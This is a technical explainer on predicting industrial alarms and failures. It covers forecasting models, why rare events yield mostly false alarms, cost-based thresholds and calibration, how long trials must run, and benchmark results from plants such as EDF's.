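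*Hybrid model-based framework for alarm anticipation* (Xu, Adhitya and Srinivasan, 2014) describes a system that predicts each variable's rate of change and converts it into the time until each critical alarm. The system combines detailed process models with historical data on how the machinery behaves, according to *Avoiding alarms* (2014) from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency that funded the work. In tests on a simulated depropanizer, a refinery column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones, the system predicted every alarm in six faults. Xu and colleagues put the gain at about 35 seconds of diagnosis time.

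The same group's 2012 Early Warning scheme shows operators these predictions beside the recent alarms. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* (Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, 2014) describes a pane that lists the alarms expected within a short window, such as the next 15 or 60 seconds. When a predicted alarm sounds, it replaces its warning in the list. Adhitya and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people diagnose faults better with this display.

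### Time-series foundation models

Villalobos and colleagues trained and tested their models on three months of the extruder's own readings. A time-series foundation model, such as Google's TimesFM or Amazon's Chronos, needs little or no further training for a new sensor because its developers have already trained it on a large and varied collection of series, including electricity demand, traffic and retail sales. Like a language model, it learns to predict the next stretch of a series from the stretches before it. The engineer supplies recent readings, and the model returns a forecast as either several possible paths or a range of values for each future step.

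A foundation model can produce the forecasts in an alarm system while the alarm rule stays the same. It can also supply the residuals for an anomaly score, which is how Martinez Gil and colleagues use one. In the first use, if the model gives a 20% chance that the tank will be above 90% in exactly 30 minutes, the chance of a crossing at some point before then may be higher, and it can't be calculated from separate ranges for each minute alone.

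A foundation model that receives only the recent levels will mistake the planned fill for a fault, just as the straight line does. Some models accept extra inputs such as a schedule. Engineers still have to supply the plant's limits, the response to each alarm and the time each response takes, because none of these are in the training data.

### Predicting the alarm directly

The extruder system forecasts 11 temperatures to predict whether an alarm will sound. A model can also be trained to predict this directly. Engineers label each past moment in the plant's records 1 if the alarm sounded within the next h minutes and 0 if it did not. They then fit a model that estimates the probability of a 1 from the data available at that moment. The inputs can include data other than measurements, such as a log of what operators did.

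In *APT* (Alarm Prediction Transformer), Strem, Dhami and colleagues (2025) built such a model with six months of data from two waste incineration plants. A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. The model takes in 15 minutes of readings from 31 process variables, along with the text of the control system's event log, which records alarms, state changes and operators' adjustments. It predicts whether an alarm will sound five minutes later and, if so, at which component.

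Strem and colleagues trained the model only on the first alarm of an episode, meaning one with no other alarm in the same part of the plant in the previous 20 minutes. Later alarms would be easier to predict, but by then the operator already knows that something is wrong. On test samples that were half alarms and half quiet periods, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was about 69 out of 100 at one plant and 86 at the other. If the score covers only the alarm class, as is usual, a system that warned every time would score 67, so the first plant's result is weak. Quiet periods greatly outnumber alarms in a working plant, so a model trained on a half-and-half sample will give probabilities that are too high unless engineers correct them.

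A direct prediction gives the operator less to check. The tank forecast shows the level rising toward 90%, while a direct model gives only a probability and perhaps the name of a component. A direct model is also harder to change. If the plant lowers the tank's limit from 90% to 85%, a system that forecasts the level needs one new number, while a direct model needs new labels and retraining. Villalobos and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping their forecaster and classifiers separate, since other alarms can then use the same forecasts.

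### Remaining useful life

Wear often develops over weeks or months, and the maintenance team wants to know a part's remaining useful life, which is the time until it can no longer do its job. Engineers estimate this by choosing a health indicator that worsens with wear and forecasting when it will reach an unacceptable value.

Suppose a bearing's vibration is 2 millimetres a second and doubles every 30 days, and the plant would stop the machine at 8. The vibration would reach that limit after two doublings, or 60 days. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 25 to 40 days, the estimate ranges from 50 to 80 days. Even 50 days is enough time to order a part that takes three weeks to arrive.

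When a plant has records of many parts that ran until they failed, a model can learn to predict remaining life directly from each day's data, labelled with the number of days left before failure. Villalobos and colleagues cite several systems that use LSTMs to follow wear, including one that combines sensors into a health index. Run-to-failure records are scarce, though, because careful plants replace parts before they break. A record that ends in a replacement shows only that the part would have lasted longer, so statistical methods called survival analysis treat the recorded time as a lower bound on the part's life. Leaving these records out would make parts appear to fail sooner than they do.

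### Predicting the next alarms in a flood

Once an alarm flood has begun, a forecast can show which alarms are likely to come next by comparing the flood with earlier ones. Parvez (2023) does this in a University of Alberta thesis, *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis*, using six months of alarm records, containing 103 floods, from a refinery's coking plant.

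When an alarm flood starts, the method discards alarms that have little connection with the others, finds similar past floods and collects the alarms that came next in them. It keeps those that past data link closely to alarms that have already sounded. In one flood, the tenth alarm arrived at 04:59:56. The method predicted an alarm that had accompanied one of those ten in 86% of past cases, and the predicted alarm sounded 13 seconds later.

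In ten test floods, the method listed on average 79% of the alarms still to come, or 89% after Parvez excluded alarms unrelated to the rest. These figures measure sensitivity, so listing alarms that never sounded does not lower them. Parvez chose the method's settings by their results on the same ten floods, so the figures would probably be lower for new floods.

The method also gives a time for each alarm, as a 95% confidence interval for the average gap between two alarms. An operator could easily misread this as the range for the next gap. Suppose 64 past gaps averaged 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. The interval for the average is 50 to 70 seconds, but the next gap could be anything from almost nothing to more than two minutes.

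With alarms 13 seconds apart, an operator can't do much to prevent the next one, so the benefit is more likely to be in diagnosis. Another method in the thesis ranks past alarm floods by how closely they match the present one, and updates the ranking as more alarms arrive. If the operator can look up what caused the closest match, the diagnosis can start there.

### Lead time and the time needed to act

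A useful warning describes what is expected to happen, when, how likely it is and what the operator can do. For the tank, it might read: "Tank likely to reach 90% at about 15:10. Chance 20% by 15:00, 80% by 15:30. Reduce inflow or switch to the spare tank." The plant must also choose the probability at which to send a warning, which depends partly on how rare the event is.

Lead time is useful only if it is longer than the time needed to act, which includes noticing the warning, deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for the process to respond. If switching to the spare tank takes 25 minutes, an operator who starts at once has a 93% chance of finishing before the level reaches 90%. If the only remedy is a road tanker that takes 45 minutes to arrive, there is about a 61% chance that the level will reach 90% first. If the operator can close a valve in two minutes, the alarm at 90% may give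 enough time, and a warning 40 minutes earlier adds little.

The same reasoning applies to a forecast's horizon. Villalobos and colleagues chose horizons of up to 15 minutes because an adjustment to the extruder can take that long to show an effect. With the slowest adjustments, even a 15-minute forecast leaves the operator no time to notice the warning and decide what to do. A five-minute forecast could help only with adjustments that take effect in less than five minutes.

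*Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm* describes an accident at a large power station in which a coal mill shut down about eight minutes after one of its temperatures reached the 50 °C alarm limit. Starting a spare mill takes at least 15 minutes, so the alarm came too late to have one running before the shutdown. On the recorded data, a forecast-based method would have issued a warning 705 seconds before the alarm, or nearly 20 minutes before the shutdown. Operators would have had almost five minutes to notice the warning and decide to start the spare.

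The method in *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm* warns when the estimated time to the limit is 568 seconds or less and the rise is unusual in level, speed and duration. In the coal mill, the temperature took at least 137 seconds longer to reach the limit than the method estimated. If it had reached the limit early by the same margin, the operators would have had at most 15 seconds to spare. In three months of normal operation, the method gave 26 false warnings for this one temperature.

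### Where forecasts fail

Some failures give no early sign in the measurements, such as when a cable snaps, lightning strikes or an electronic part fails. If a component fails at random once in five years on average, whatever its age or condition, the chance that it fails in the next hour is about one in 44,000, and no model can improve on that estimate from the sensor readings. Strem and colleagues note a related limit of their data, that the change behind an alarm may not yet be visible five minutes before it. The extruder's third alarm covers either a melted heating element or a broken sensor cable. The element may overheat first, but a cable can break without warning, so the average result for that alarm could be good even if the results for one of the causes are poor.

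Other failures do give signs, but the plant has recorded too few of them for a model to learn from. In simulations for *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm*, a neural network trained on 100 abnormal rises predicted the time to the alarm well, but one trained on only five reacted after a long delay. In the waste incineration data, about a fifth of the alarm types account for 90% of the alarms, and four of the 102 types at one plant do not appear in the training data. Process simulations can supply some of the missing cases. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) trains models on simulated data to estimate the probability that a given process state will lead to a rare event. The quality of these estimates depends on the simulation, which may leave out the way a real plant fails.

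A model can also make confident predictions about conditions outside its training data. When Villalobos and colleagues gave their temperature classifier a series of pressure readings, it predicted a temperature alarm with a probability of almost 100%. They then changed the network's last layer so that it could output "unknown", and it classified the pressure readings that way. However, the change also lowered the probability that the classifier assigned to a real temperature alarm from 99% to 51%.

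Errors also grow as the forecast looks further ahead. The forecast of the tank's level is uncertain by 4 points at 20 minutes and by 12 at an hour. A plant that wants more lead time must therefore accept more false warnings or miss more events, unless it can find better inputs, such as the transfer schedule.

Operators' actions can also bias a model trained on past records. Suppose a tank's level has risen like this 50 times. On 45 occasions an operator opened a drain and no alarm sounded. On the other five nobody acted, and the alarm sounded four times. A model that predicts alarms from the level alone will estimate a probability of 4 in 50, or 8%, but the probability if nobody acts is 80%. The 8% is a correct forecast for a plant where operators usually step in, but it is dangerously low as a warning, because the operator needs to know what will happen without a response. Including operators'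 actions as an input helps if the records contain enough cases in which nobody acted. Forecast-based warnings that work create the same problem, because when an operator acts on a warning and prevents an alarm, the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

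## Why can an accurate detector still give mostly false alarms?

A detector that checks a plant once a minute runs 525,600 checks a year, nearly all of them when nothing is wrong. A tiny chance of error on each of those checks adds up to hundreds of false alarms, while there can be no more true alarms than real events. Precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real event, therefore depends on how rare the events are as well as on how good the detector is.

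### Precision from three numbers

Let p be the base rate, here the probability that an event is present at any one decision. Let s be the sensitivity and f the false-alarm probability, meaning the chance of a warning when nothing is wrong. Over many decisions, a share ps produce true warnings and a share (1 − p)f produce false ones, so

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that, for fixed s and f, precision falls toward zero as events become rarer.

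Suppose a unit has four events a year, and its detector catches 90% of them and flags 0.1% of normal minutes. In an average year, it gives 3.6 true alarms and 526 false ones, so its precision is 3.6/529, or 0.7%. To reach 50% precision, false alarms would have to fall to 3.6 a year, which requires a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 146,000 per minute.

Each alarm is still strong evidence of an event. Before it sounds, the odds of an event in that minute are about 1 to 131,400. An alarm is 900 times as likely during an event as in a normal minute, so it raises the odds to 1 to 146. The detector classifies 99.9% of minutes correctly, but this accuracy is not very informative, because a detector that never warned would misclassify only four minutes a year.

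Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive warning systems with very strict thresholds often have low precision, because dangerous conditions are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) worked through the same problem for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, since a driver may go years without a collision.

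The same detector can therefore seem excellent in one plant and useless in another, depending on how common faults are. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey simulated an alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm probability of 40%. When 5% of the items it checked were faulty, 10% of its alarms were correct. When 80% were faulty, 90% were correct. A detector that a vendor tests on data full of faults will give a much larger share of false alarms in a plant where faults are rare.

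A detector can also score well on ranking measures and still give mostly false alarms. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors that look for defects in product photographs. One gave a defective item a higher score than a normal one about 97% of the time. At the threshold Deng set, it caught 71% of small point defects and flagged 6.8% of normal images. If one item in 1,000 on a production line had such a defect, about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

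Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. These were nuisance alarms rather than false ones, so a better detector of that activity would not remove them.

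### More units and more scores

A console that covers 50 such units receives 72 false alarms a day, half the guideline rate for alarms of all kinds. True alarms increase in the same proportion, to 180 a year, so precision stays at 0.7%. The operator gets about one true alarm every two days, among nearly 150 false ones.

Adding anomaly scores to a single unit lowers precision, because each score brings more false alarms while the number of real events stays the same. Twenty independent scores that each flag 0.1% of normal minutes produce about 10,500 false alarms a year for the same four events.

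The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm probability by the number of scores, so each of the 20 would flag 0.005% of normal minutes. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) applied it to software that checks every day whether the data entering a machine-learning model have changed. With the correction, all three methods tested gave substantially fewer false alarms over 30 days of checks but missed more real changes.

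### Flagged minutes and alarm episodes

The figure of 526 false alarms is right only if each flagged minute is a separate alarm. In practice, a score often stays above its threshold for several minutes. If false flags come in runs of ten, the operator hears about 53 false alarms a year, and precision, counted per alarm, rises to about 6%.

True flags also come in runs. If each of the four events lasts two hours and the detector flags 90% of those minutes, it produces 432 true flagged minutes and 525 false ones, so precision is 45% by the minute. If each run counts as one alarm and the false flags come in runs of ten, only four of 57 alarms are true, or 7%. The 7% figure is the better guide for an operator who has to look into each alarm.

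A plant should find out whether a published figure counts samples or whole disturbances. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, reports results per sample and warns that they measure the share of disturbed moments a detector flags, not the share of disturbances it detects. At one decision every 30 seconds, a false-alarm probability of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. These figures are upper limits on interruptions. One of the detectors Blakely tested produces one score for every 20 from the others, so it raises fewer alarms at the same false-alarm probability.

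The F1 score usually counts individual time points, so a detector that flags every minute of one long event can score well despite a dozen short false alarms. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example of a method that ranks first by F1 but clearly lower by a measure that penalises each separate false alarm.

### What forecasting changes

The same formula applies to forecast-based warnings, which also have a false-alarm probability and a base rate, but each forecast decision can cover a longer period. Suppose a model decides once a day, at midnight, whether to warn of an event in the next 24 hours. With four events a year, about one decision in 91 concerns a day with an event, compared with one in 131,400 for the minute-by-minute detector. A false-alarm probability of 1% on the other 361 days gives 3.6 false warnings a year.

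| Decisions | False-alarm probability | False warnings a year | True warnings a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 0.1% | 1,051 | 3.6 | 0.3% |
| Every minute | 0.1% | 526 | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| Every minute | 1 in 146,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| Once a day | 1% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| Once a day | 0.1% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 91% |

The daily model's 1% and the rate of 1 in 146,000 both allow 3.6 false warnings a year, although 1% looks much easier to achieve. The daily model has an advantage only if it uses the day's data well, for example by averaging out noise that lasts a few minutes. An anomaly score can do this too. *Enabling Co-Innovation for a Successful Digital Transformation in Wind Energy* (2022) describes a wind turbine monitor that makes no forecast, but averages its residuals over each day and warns only if at least three of the past seven days were abnormal.

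Better inputs, such as the transfer schedule in the tank example, can also lower the false-alarm probability of either kind of warning.

A model that decides less often misses more fast events. A daily model that runs at midnight sees no sign of a fault that starts at 09:00 and trips the plant at 11:00, so it can reach 90% sensitivity only for faults that develop over days.

A longer warning period also makes a warning more likely to be true by chance. EDP's *HTW 2018* (2018), the contest rules set by an energy company that runs wind farms, counts a warning as true if the failure follows 2 to 60 days later. If a unit has four failures a year at random times, a warning on a randomly chosen day would be true 47% of the time. EDP also requires the warning to identify the right turbine and component, which makes a lucky guess less likely. For a component that fails once in two years, a random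 warning would be true about 8% of the time. Any precision figure for a forecast should be compared with the precision of random warnings.

### Longer lead time, weaker evidence

Signs of a fault are usually faint at first. Suppose a machine's daily score is normally distributed, and its average is 3.6 standard deviations higher on the day before a failure than on healthy days. A threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the healthy average then catches 90% of failures and gives a false warning on 1% of healthy days.

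A week before the failure, the score may have risen only half as far. With the same threshold, the chance of a warning on that day is 30%. With four failures a year, the plant would get 1.2 true warnings and 3.6 false ones, a precision of 25%. To warn of 90% of failures a week ahead, it would need to lower the threshold to about 0.5 standard deviations. It would then get false warnings on 30% of healthy days, or 109 a year, and precision would fall to 3%.

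Some early warnings are unnecessary even though the measurement behind them was correct. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* separates two causes of unnecessary collision warnings in cars. Either a sensor error reports a hazard where there is none, or a real hazard goes away before the driver reaches it. Better sensors reduce the first kind of unnecessary warning, but the second becomes more common as warnings come earlier, because the situation has more time to change. In a plant, for example, a level rising toward its limit may stop rising when a unit downstream restarts.

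### When a warning is worth acting on

A precision of 50%, or even 25%, may be good enough. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions, which *GenCast* (2023), on a weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Acting costs C whether or not the event comes. Not acting costs the loss L if the event comes, which happens with probability P. The expected cost of not acting is PL, so it pays to act when PL is greater than C, or

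P > C / L.

For a plant, L is the loss that acting would avoid. Utility Analytics' *EPRI Develops AI Model to Reduce Wind Turbine Operations Costs* reports that replacing a wind turbine's gearbox can cost $350,000, and that early detection may reduce this to a repair of $15,000 to $70,000. If the repair costs $70,000, early detection avoids a loss of $280,000, which is L. Boldare's *How to create predictive maintenance software for wind turbines*, a vendor's page, says that a replacement can cost 20 times as much as an inspection, which would make an inspection $17,500. An inspection is then worth its cost if the probability of damage is above 17,500/280,000, or about 6%.

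Without warnings, a wind farm with four developing gearbox faults a year would pay $1.12 million more than if it caught them all early. With the daily warnings above, it would pay for about seven inspections and miss one fault in ten, at a total cost of about $238,000. That would save about $880,000, even though half of the inspections would find nothing. Inspecting a gearbox after every alarm from the minute-by-minute detector would cost $9.3 million.

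Acting on low-precision warnings can lose money when failures are cheap. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) describes a fleet of devices for which each true warning saves $44 and each false one wastes $55. Acting on a warning is worthwhile only if the probability of a failure is above 55/(44 + 55), or 56%. A warning with a precision of 50% would be well worth an inspection on the wind farm, but it would lose money on these devices.

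The choice between detectors also depends on these costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compared several detectors by the total cost of their false alarms and the faulty stretches of data they missed. Of two closely matched detectors, one was cheaper only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a miss. A caveat that applies widely is that real maintenance costs depend on when the first alarm arrives and whether repeated alarms during the same fault cost anything.

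The rule also assumes that acting on a warning works. If an inspection finds the damage only half the time, it avoids half as much loss on average, and the threshold doubles to about 13%. The rule leaves out how a false warning affects the operator's response to the next one. A plant could include that effect in C if it knew the size.

### Why the probability has to be calibrated

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. A forecast is calibrated if the event follows about 20% of the time when the forecast is 20%, about 60% of the time when it is 60%, and so on. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses the phrase "at face value" for acting on the stated probability without checking its calibration.

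*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining several probabilities into one, shows that the true probability gives the lowest cost whatever the ratio of C to L, and that a wrong one costs money only when it changes the decision. On the wind farm, a forecast of 40% when the true probability is 20% does no harm, because both are above the 6% threshold. A forecast of 10% when the true probability is 3% leads to an inspection that costs $17,500 and avoids an expected loss of only $8,400.

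An anomaly score is not a probability of failure, so it cannot be compared directly with the cost-loss ratio C/L. Converting it to one requires three quantities: how often a healthy plant produces a score that high, how often a failing plant does, and the base rate of failure. Data from healthy operation provide only the first. A conformal p-value estimates that first quantity, so a threshold based on it can have a well-calibrated false-alarm rate without giving a calibrated probability of failure. Estimating the second quantity requires records of failures, which accumulate slowly at a plant with four failures a year.

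A model that predicts the event directly produces a probability, but if it was trained on equal numbers of days with and without an event, it overstates the risk, as the waste incineration model would. Suppose such a model gives a probability of 90% for tomorrow, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the plant, days without an event outnumber days with one by 90 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 90, a probability of 9%. This is still high enough to justify inspecting a gearbox, but far too low for the $99 device failures.

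Engineers can also avoid probabilities by trying many thresholds on past data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Weather researchers score forecasts in a similar way. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on predicting extreme rain, tries every available threshold for each ratio of C to L and reports the best result on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is the best policy without any forecast. The daily warnings on the wind farm would score 0.84 on this scale. Searching for a threshold also works with a raw anomaly score, but it requires past events, and engineers must repeat it whenever the costs or the base rate change. A threshold will also look better than it is if it is evaluated on the same data used to choose it.

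For worn parts, the threshold can apply to a predicted failure rate instead. *The latent state hazard model, with application to wind turbine reliability* (2016) sets that threshold using the costs of replacing a part before and after it fails.

### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

So far, a warning has counted as true if the event followed. By that test, a warning that leads an operator to prevent the event is a false alarm.

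When operators prevent the events they are warned about, a warning system can appear much less accurate than it is. The daily model gives 3.6 true and 3.6 false warnings a year. Suppose operators prevent 80% of the events it warns them about. The record then contains 0.7 warnings a year that were followed by an event and 6.5 that were not followed by one, so precision appears to be 10% instead of 50%. Sensitivity appears to fall from 90% to 64%, because prevented events drop out of the count while missed ones stay in. If operators prevented every event they were warned about, precision and sensitivity would both appear to be zero, even though the system was very useful.

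Skilled operators also lower precision by making the events themselves rarer. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* points out that good operators keep the plant away from trouble before any warning is due, and it demonstrates the effect in an experiment with a process-control task. If a better crew cuts the events from four a year to two, the daily model gives 1.8 true warnings a year and the same 3.6 false ones. Its precision is then 33%. This is not a recording error, because a larger share of the alarms the crew receives are false.

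Plants can score a warning that someone acted on in several ways, each with a weakness. An inspection can confirm that damage was present, but not that the part would have failed within the forecast period. *Enabling Co-Innovation* notes that after a repair nobody can know how the fault would have developed. For a tank or a reactor, engineers can simulate what would have happened without the operator's action, if they have a good enough process model. They can also compare the forecast with measurements taken before the operator stepped in, but this tests only the early part of the forecast.

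A silent trial avoids the problem by running the system without showing its warnings to operators. Its figures are accurate except when operators prevent an event by responding to their ordinary alarms. But the plant doesn't benefit from the warnings during the trial, and nobody should withhold a credible warning of a dangerous event. Showing operators a random half of the warnings would measure the benefit directly. With 3.6 warned events a year, each half would cover about two a year, so the comparison would take many years on one unit.

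Timing rules cause further disputes. Under EDP's rules, a missed failure costs a replacement and a false warning costs an inspection. A true warning saves the difference between the costs of replacement and repair, multiplied by the number of days' notice and divided by 60. With the gearbox figures above, 60 days' notice saves $280,000 and 30 days' notice saves $140,000. A warning 61 days ahead counts as a false alarm and costs an inspection.

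*Enabling Co-Innovation for a Successful Digital Transformation in Wind Energy* applied these rules to EDP's own detector and five submitted by others. One of the five gave alarms before most of the failures, but so early that the rules counted most of these alarms as false. Extending the limit from 60 to 90 days improved another detector's result by more than €100,000. Over the 20 months of training data, all six detectors had net losses of between €50,000 and €250,000. The paper concludes that a detector can be worse than none, but the losses don't show this, because they include the cost of every failure a detector missed, which the plant would have paid even without a detector. A detector that never warned would also have a large loss. The totals can be used to rank the six detectors, but not to tell whether any of them was better than having none.

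### How long a trial must run

The blind test of those detectors lasted four months and contained one failure. Catching one failure out of one is weak evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how weak. If a detector's sensitivity is s, the probability that it catches n independent events in a row is sⁿ. At 95% confidence, a trial with no misses rules out every value of s for which sⁿ is below 5%. The lowest sensitivity that remains possible is therefore

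s = 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector catches the only event that occurs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 5%. If it catches four out of four, a full year of events on the unit in the example, the bound is 47%. Even with that perfect record, the plant could not rule out that the detector misses half of all events.

To show a sensitivity above 90%, the detector has to catch 29 events out of 29, which takes more than seven years if four events occur a year. One miss raises the requirement to 46 events. Even a detector with a true sensitivity of 98% would catch all 29 only 56% of the time.

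The same formula applies to false alarms. Deng calculates that showing a false alarm rate of at most 1%, at 95% confidence, takes at least 299 normal samples without a false alarm, and showing a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. For a model that decides once a day, 299 samples take about ten months. A month without a false alarm shows, at the same confidence, only that the daily probability is below 9.5%, which would still allow 34 false alarms a year. A detector that decides every minute collects samples much faster, but Deng's figures require independent samples, so an hour in which the same disturbance affects every reading may count as only one.

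Precision is also hard to estimate. If a year's trial gives seven warnings, of which four are true, the observed precision is 57%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 90%. That is enough to justify inspections on the wind farm, where the threshold is 6%, but it doesn't show whether acting on warnings is justified for the $99 device failures, where the threshold is 56%.

Pooling similar units shortens the wait, since ten units with four events each a year would produce 29 events in about nine months. Pooling assumes that the detector works equally well on all ten units and that their failures are alike, so the plant should check each unit's results before combining them. It should also fix the threshold and the definition of a true warning before the trial starts. Otherwise its engineers could adjust both until all four events they already have count as detected.

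## What do tests on industrial data show about the two approaches?

Few plants have recorded the dozens of failures that a convincing trial needs, so researchers mostly test detectors on simulators, test rigs, or healthy recordings with faults added. In tests from 2025 and 2026, small models fitted to a plant's own healthy data often matched or beat large neural networks, and some methods that did well on a simulator did badly on a real plant. Researchers have tested forecast-based warnings less often, and they seldom report the number of false alarms.

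### Foundation models against small fitted models

Wen and Chen compared time-series foundation models with small models on three kinds of data. The first was NASA's simulation of 100 jet engines, each run until it failed. They fitted the small models to healthy stretches of 30 operating cycles, then checked whether the anomaly score was higher in the last 30 cycles before failure. The other two were recordings of factory pumps, some of them faulty, and hourly electricity readings from 12 buildings with artificial faults added.

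The table gives the chance that a faulty stretch scores higher than a healthy one (guessing would give 50%) and the average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds.

| Data | Model | Faulty scored above healthy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | small autoencoder | 95.7% | 0.90 |
| Jet engines | MOMENT (foundation model) | 73.1% | 0.31 |
| Pump sounds | one-class support vector machine | 69.4% | 0.73 |
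| Pump sounds | MOMENT | 55.0% | 0.59 |
| Building electricity | LightGBM (small forecaster) | 70.4% | 0.16 |
| Building electricity | TimesFM (foundation model) | 72.4% | 0.16 |

Precision and average precision both depend on the base rate of faults. Half of the pump recordings were faulty, so a random score would have an average precision of about 0.50, and MOMENT did little better. About 17% of the engine stretches came from the last 30 cycles, a larger share than in service, so the small autoencoder's precision of 78% at its chosen threshold would be much lower in service.

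TimesFM forecast the buildings' electricity use with the smallest errors, but this did little to improve detection. At the chosen threshold, it caught 63% of the faulty readings, but only 4% of the readings it flagged were faulty. Shi and colleagues also found that lower forecast error did not always improve detection on HAI, a test rig for industrial control systems. Extra training cut one detector's forecast error on normal data by 27%. Its average precision at detecting attacks fell from 0.57 to 0.45 with a healthy reference recalculated for the new model, but rose to 0.59 with the old reference.

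MOMENT also took 13 milliseconds to score one stretch of engine data, while the small autoencoder took 0.3. Its file was 138 megabytes, compared with 14 kilobytes for the autoencoder. The delay doesn't matter for a pump scored once a minute, but the file size could rule out a small controller. Wen and Chen tested fairly small foundation models without further training, so larger or retrained ones might do better.

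### From the simulator to a real plant

Blakely altered recordings of normal operation in ways that an attacker might, then scored 11 detectors on the altered recordings. One set of recordings came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use for such tests. The other came from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely allowed each detector a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

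When a sensor drifted slowly, the better of two neural networks flagged every affected reading on the simulator but 10% on the real sodium facility. For an artificial oscillation in flow, the best of four classical methods, such as T-squared, flagged every affected reading on the simulator but 6% on the facility. The best classical method still flagged all affected readings for seven of the nine disturbances on the facility, while neither neural network flagged more than 12% for any of them. Comparing the best of four methods with the best of two favours the classical group, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

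No detector caught an attack that replayed old healthy readings in place of live ones. A detector that judges each reading by whether it looks healthy will miss such an attack.

The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator better than their detection rates did, and only about 22% of pairs changed order at the 0.1% setting. A plant could therefore use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but not to predict how many faults each will catch. Blakely cites a broader benchmark by Hartung and colleagues, who ran 30 methods on the same simulator and two pilot plants. Scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

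Some of the drop in performance on real data comes from the threshold alone. On the SWaT water-treatment recordings, fixed thresholds flagged about 80% of normal readings. Shi and colleagues tried a threshold that adjusted to recent anomaly scores. With one detector, it flagged only 3.3% of normal readings and still caught 71% of attack readings. With another, it flagged 10.4% of normal readings and caught only 16% of attack readings, so that detector also needed a new reference for healthy operation.

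Shi and colleagues then updated the reference only where scores had stayed high for most of a recording. Averaged over 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the chance that a detector scored an attack reading above a normal one was 81% with this rule, 75% without updates and 76% with updates everywhere. The rule depends on the whole recording, so a live system couldn't apply it. In a set of short batch processes, the rule selected 17 recordings for updating, but updating helped in only five.

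### Twenty-five years of cooling water

*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using real events over a long period. The data are hourly records from 1996 to 2021 from the Blayais nuclear plant, owned by EDF, France's main electricity company. The plant draws cooling water from an estuary, and decaying leaves can clog its filters and force a reactor to shut down. The records contain 20 such shutdowns, grouped in six periods.

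Parrino and colleagues ran 29 anomaly detectors on 13 series, including the pressure drop across the filters, river flow and water level. They credited high scores up to three days before an event but not after it. Most detectors found the two obvious groups of shutdowns, but few found the isolated ones.

Many detectors also gave the same false alarms. Two of these coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, which changed the readings without any clogging. Another came in March 2007, when a high river flow and then a very high tide created ideal conditions for clogging. Staff may have stepped in early and prevented a shutdown, in which case a correct alarm was counted as false.

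Averaging the scores of all 29 detectors gave one of the six best results, but it can't remove a false alarm that most of the detectors share. A maintenance schedule would remove the two false alarms caused by planned shutdowns. EDF has not put any of the 29 detectors into operation.

### TAMIS at EDF

EDF has put a different detector, TAMIS, into daily use. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on production forecasts rather than on plant sensors. Each day EDF forecasts the next day's operation of its power stations and reservoirs, with 48 half-hourly values per series. TAMIS gives each forecast an anomaly score, which does not predict failures but lets experts find data errors or odd schedules before anyone relies on the forecast.

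The system reduces each day's 48 values to 20 features, such as the maximum, the largest jump and the number of missing values. One detector measures how rare each feature value is, and another measures how far it lies beyond past extremes. A small model trained on labelled days combines the two.

Experts labelled 6,931 days, of which 376 were abnormal. On the main dataset, TAMIS reached an average precision of 0.84, compared with 0.23 for the best detector that worked on the raw values. On separate hydraulic and thermal production datasets, it reached 0.59 and 0.56. The thermal dataset contained only 12 abnormal days, so one or two more hits or misses could change that figure noticeably. When Vautier and colleagues trained TAMIS on the main dataset and applied it unchanged to the thermal one, its average precision fell by about 34%.

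Before TAMIS, the experts complained mainly about the number of alarms. With one score a day for each of the 9,453 series in the three datasets, a false-alarm probability of 1% would produce about 95 false alerts daily. TAMIS instead ranks the scores and emails a short report of the most abnormal cases. Experts told the developers that they could sort through alerts more efficiently and focus on the most serious ones. They also found the features useful as clues to physical causes.

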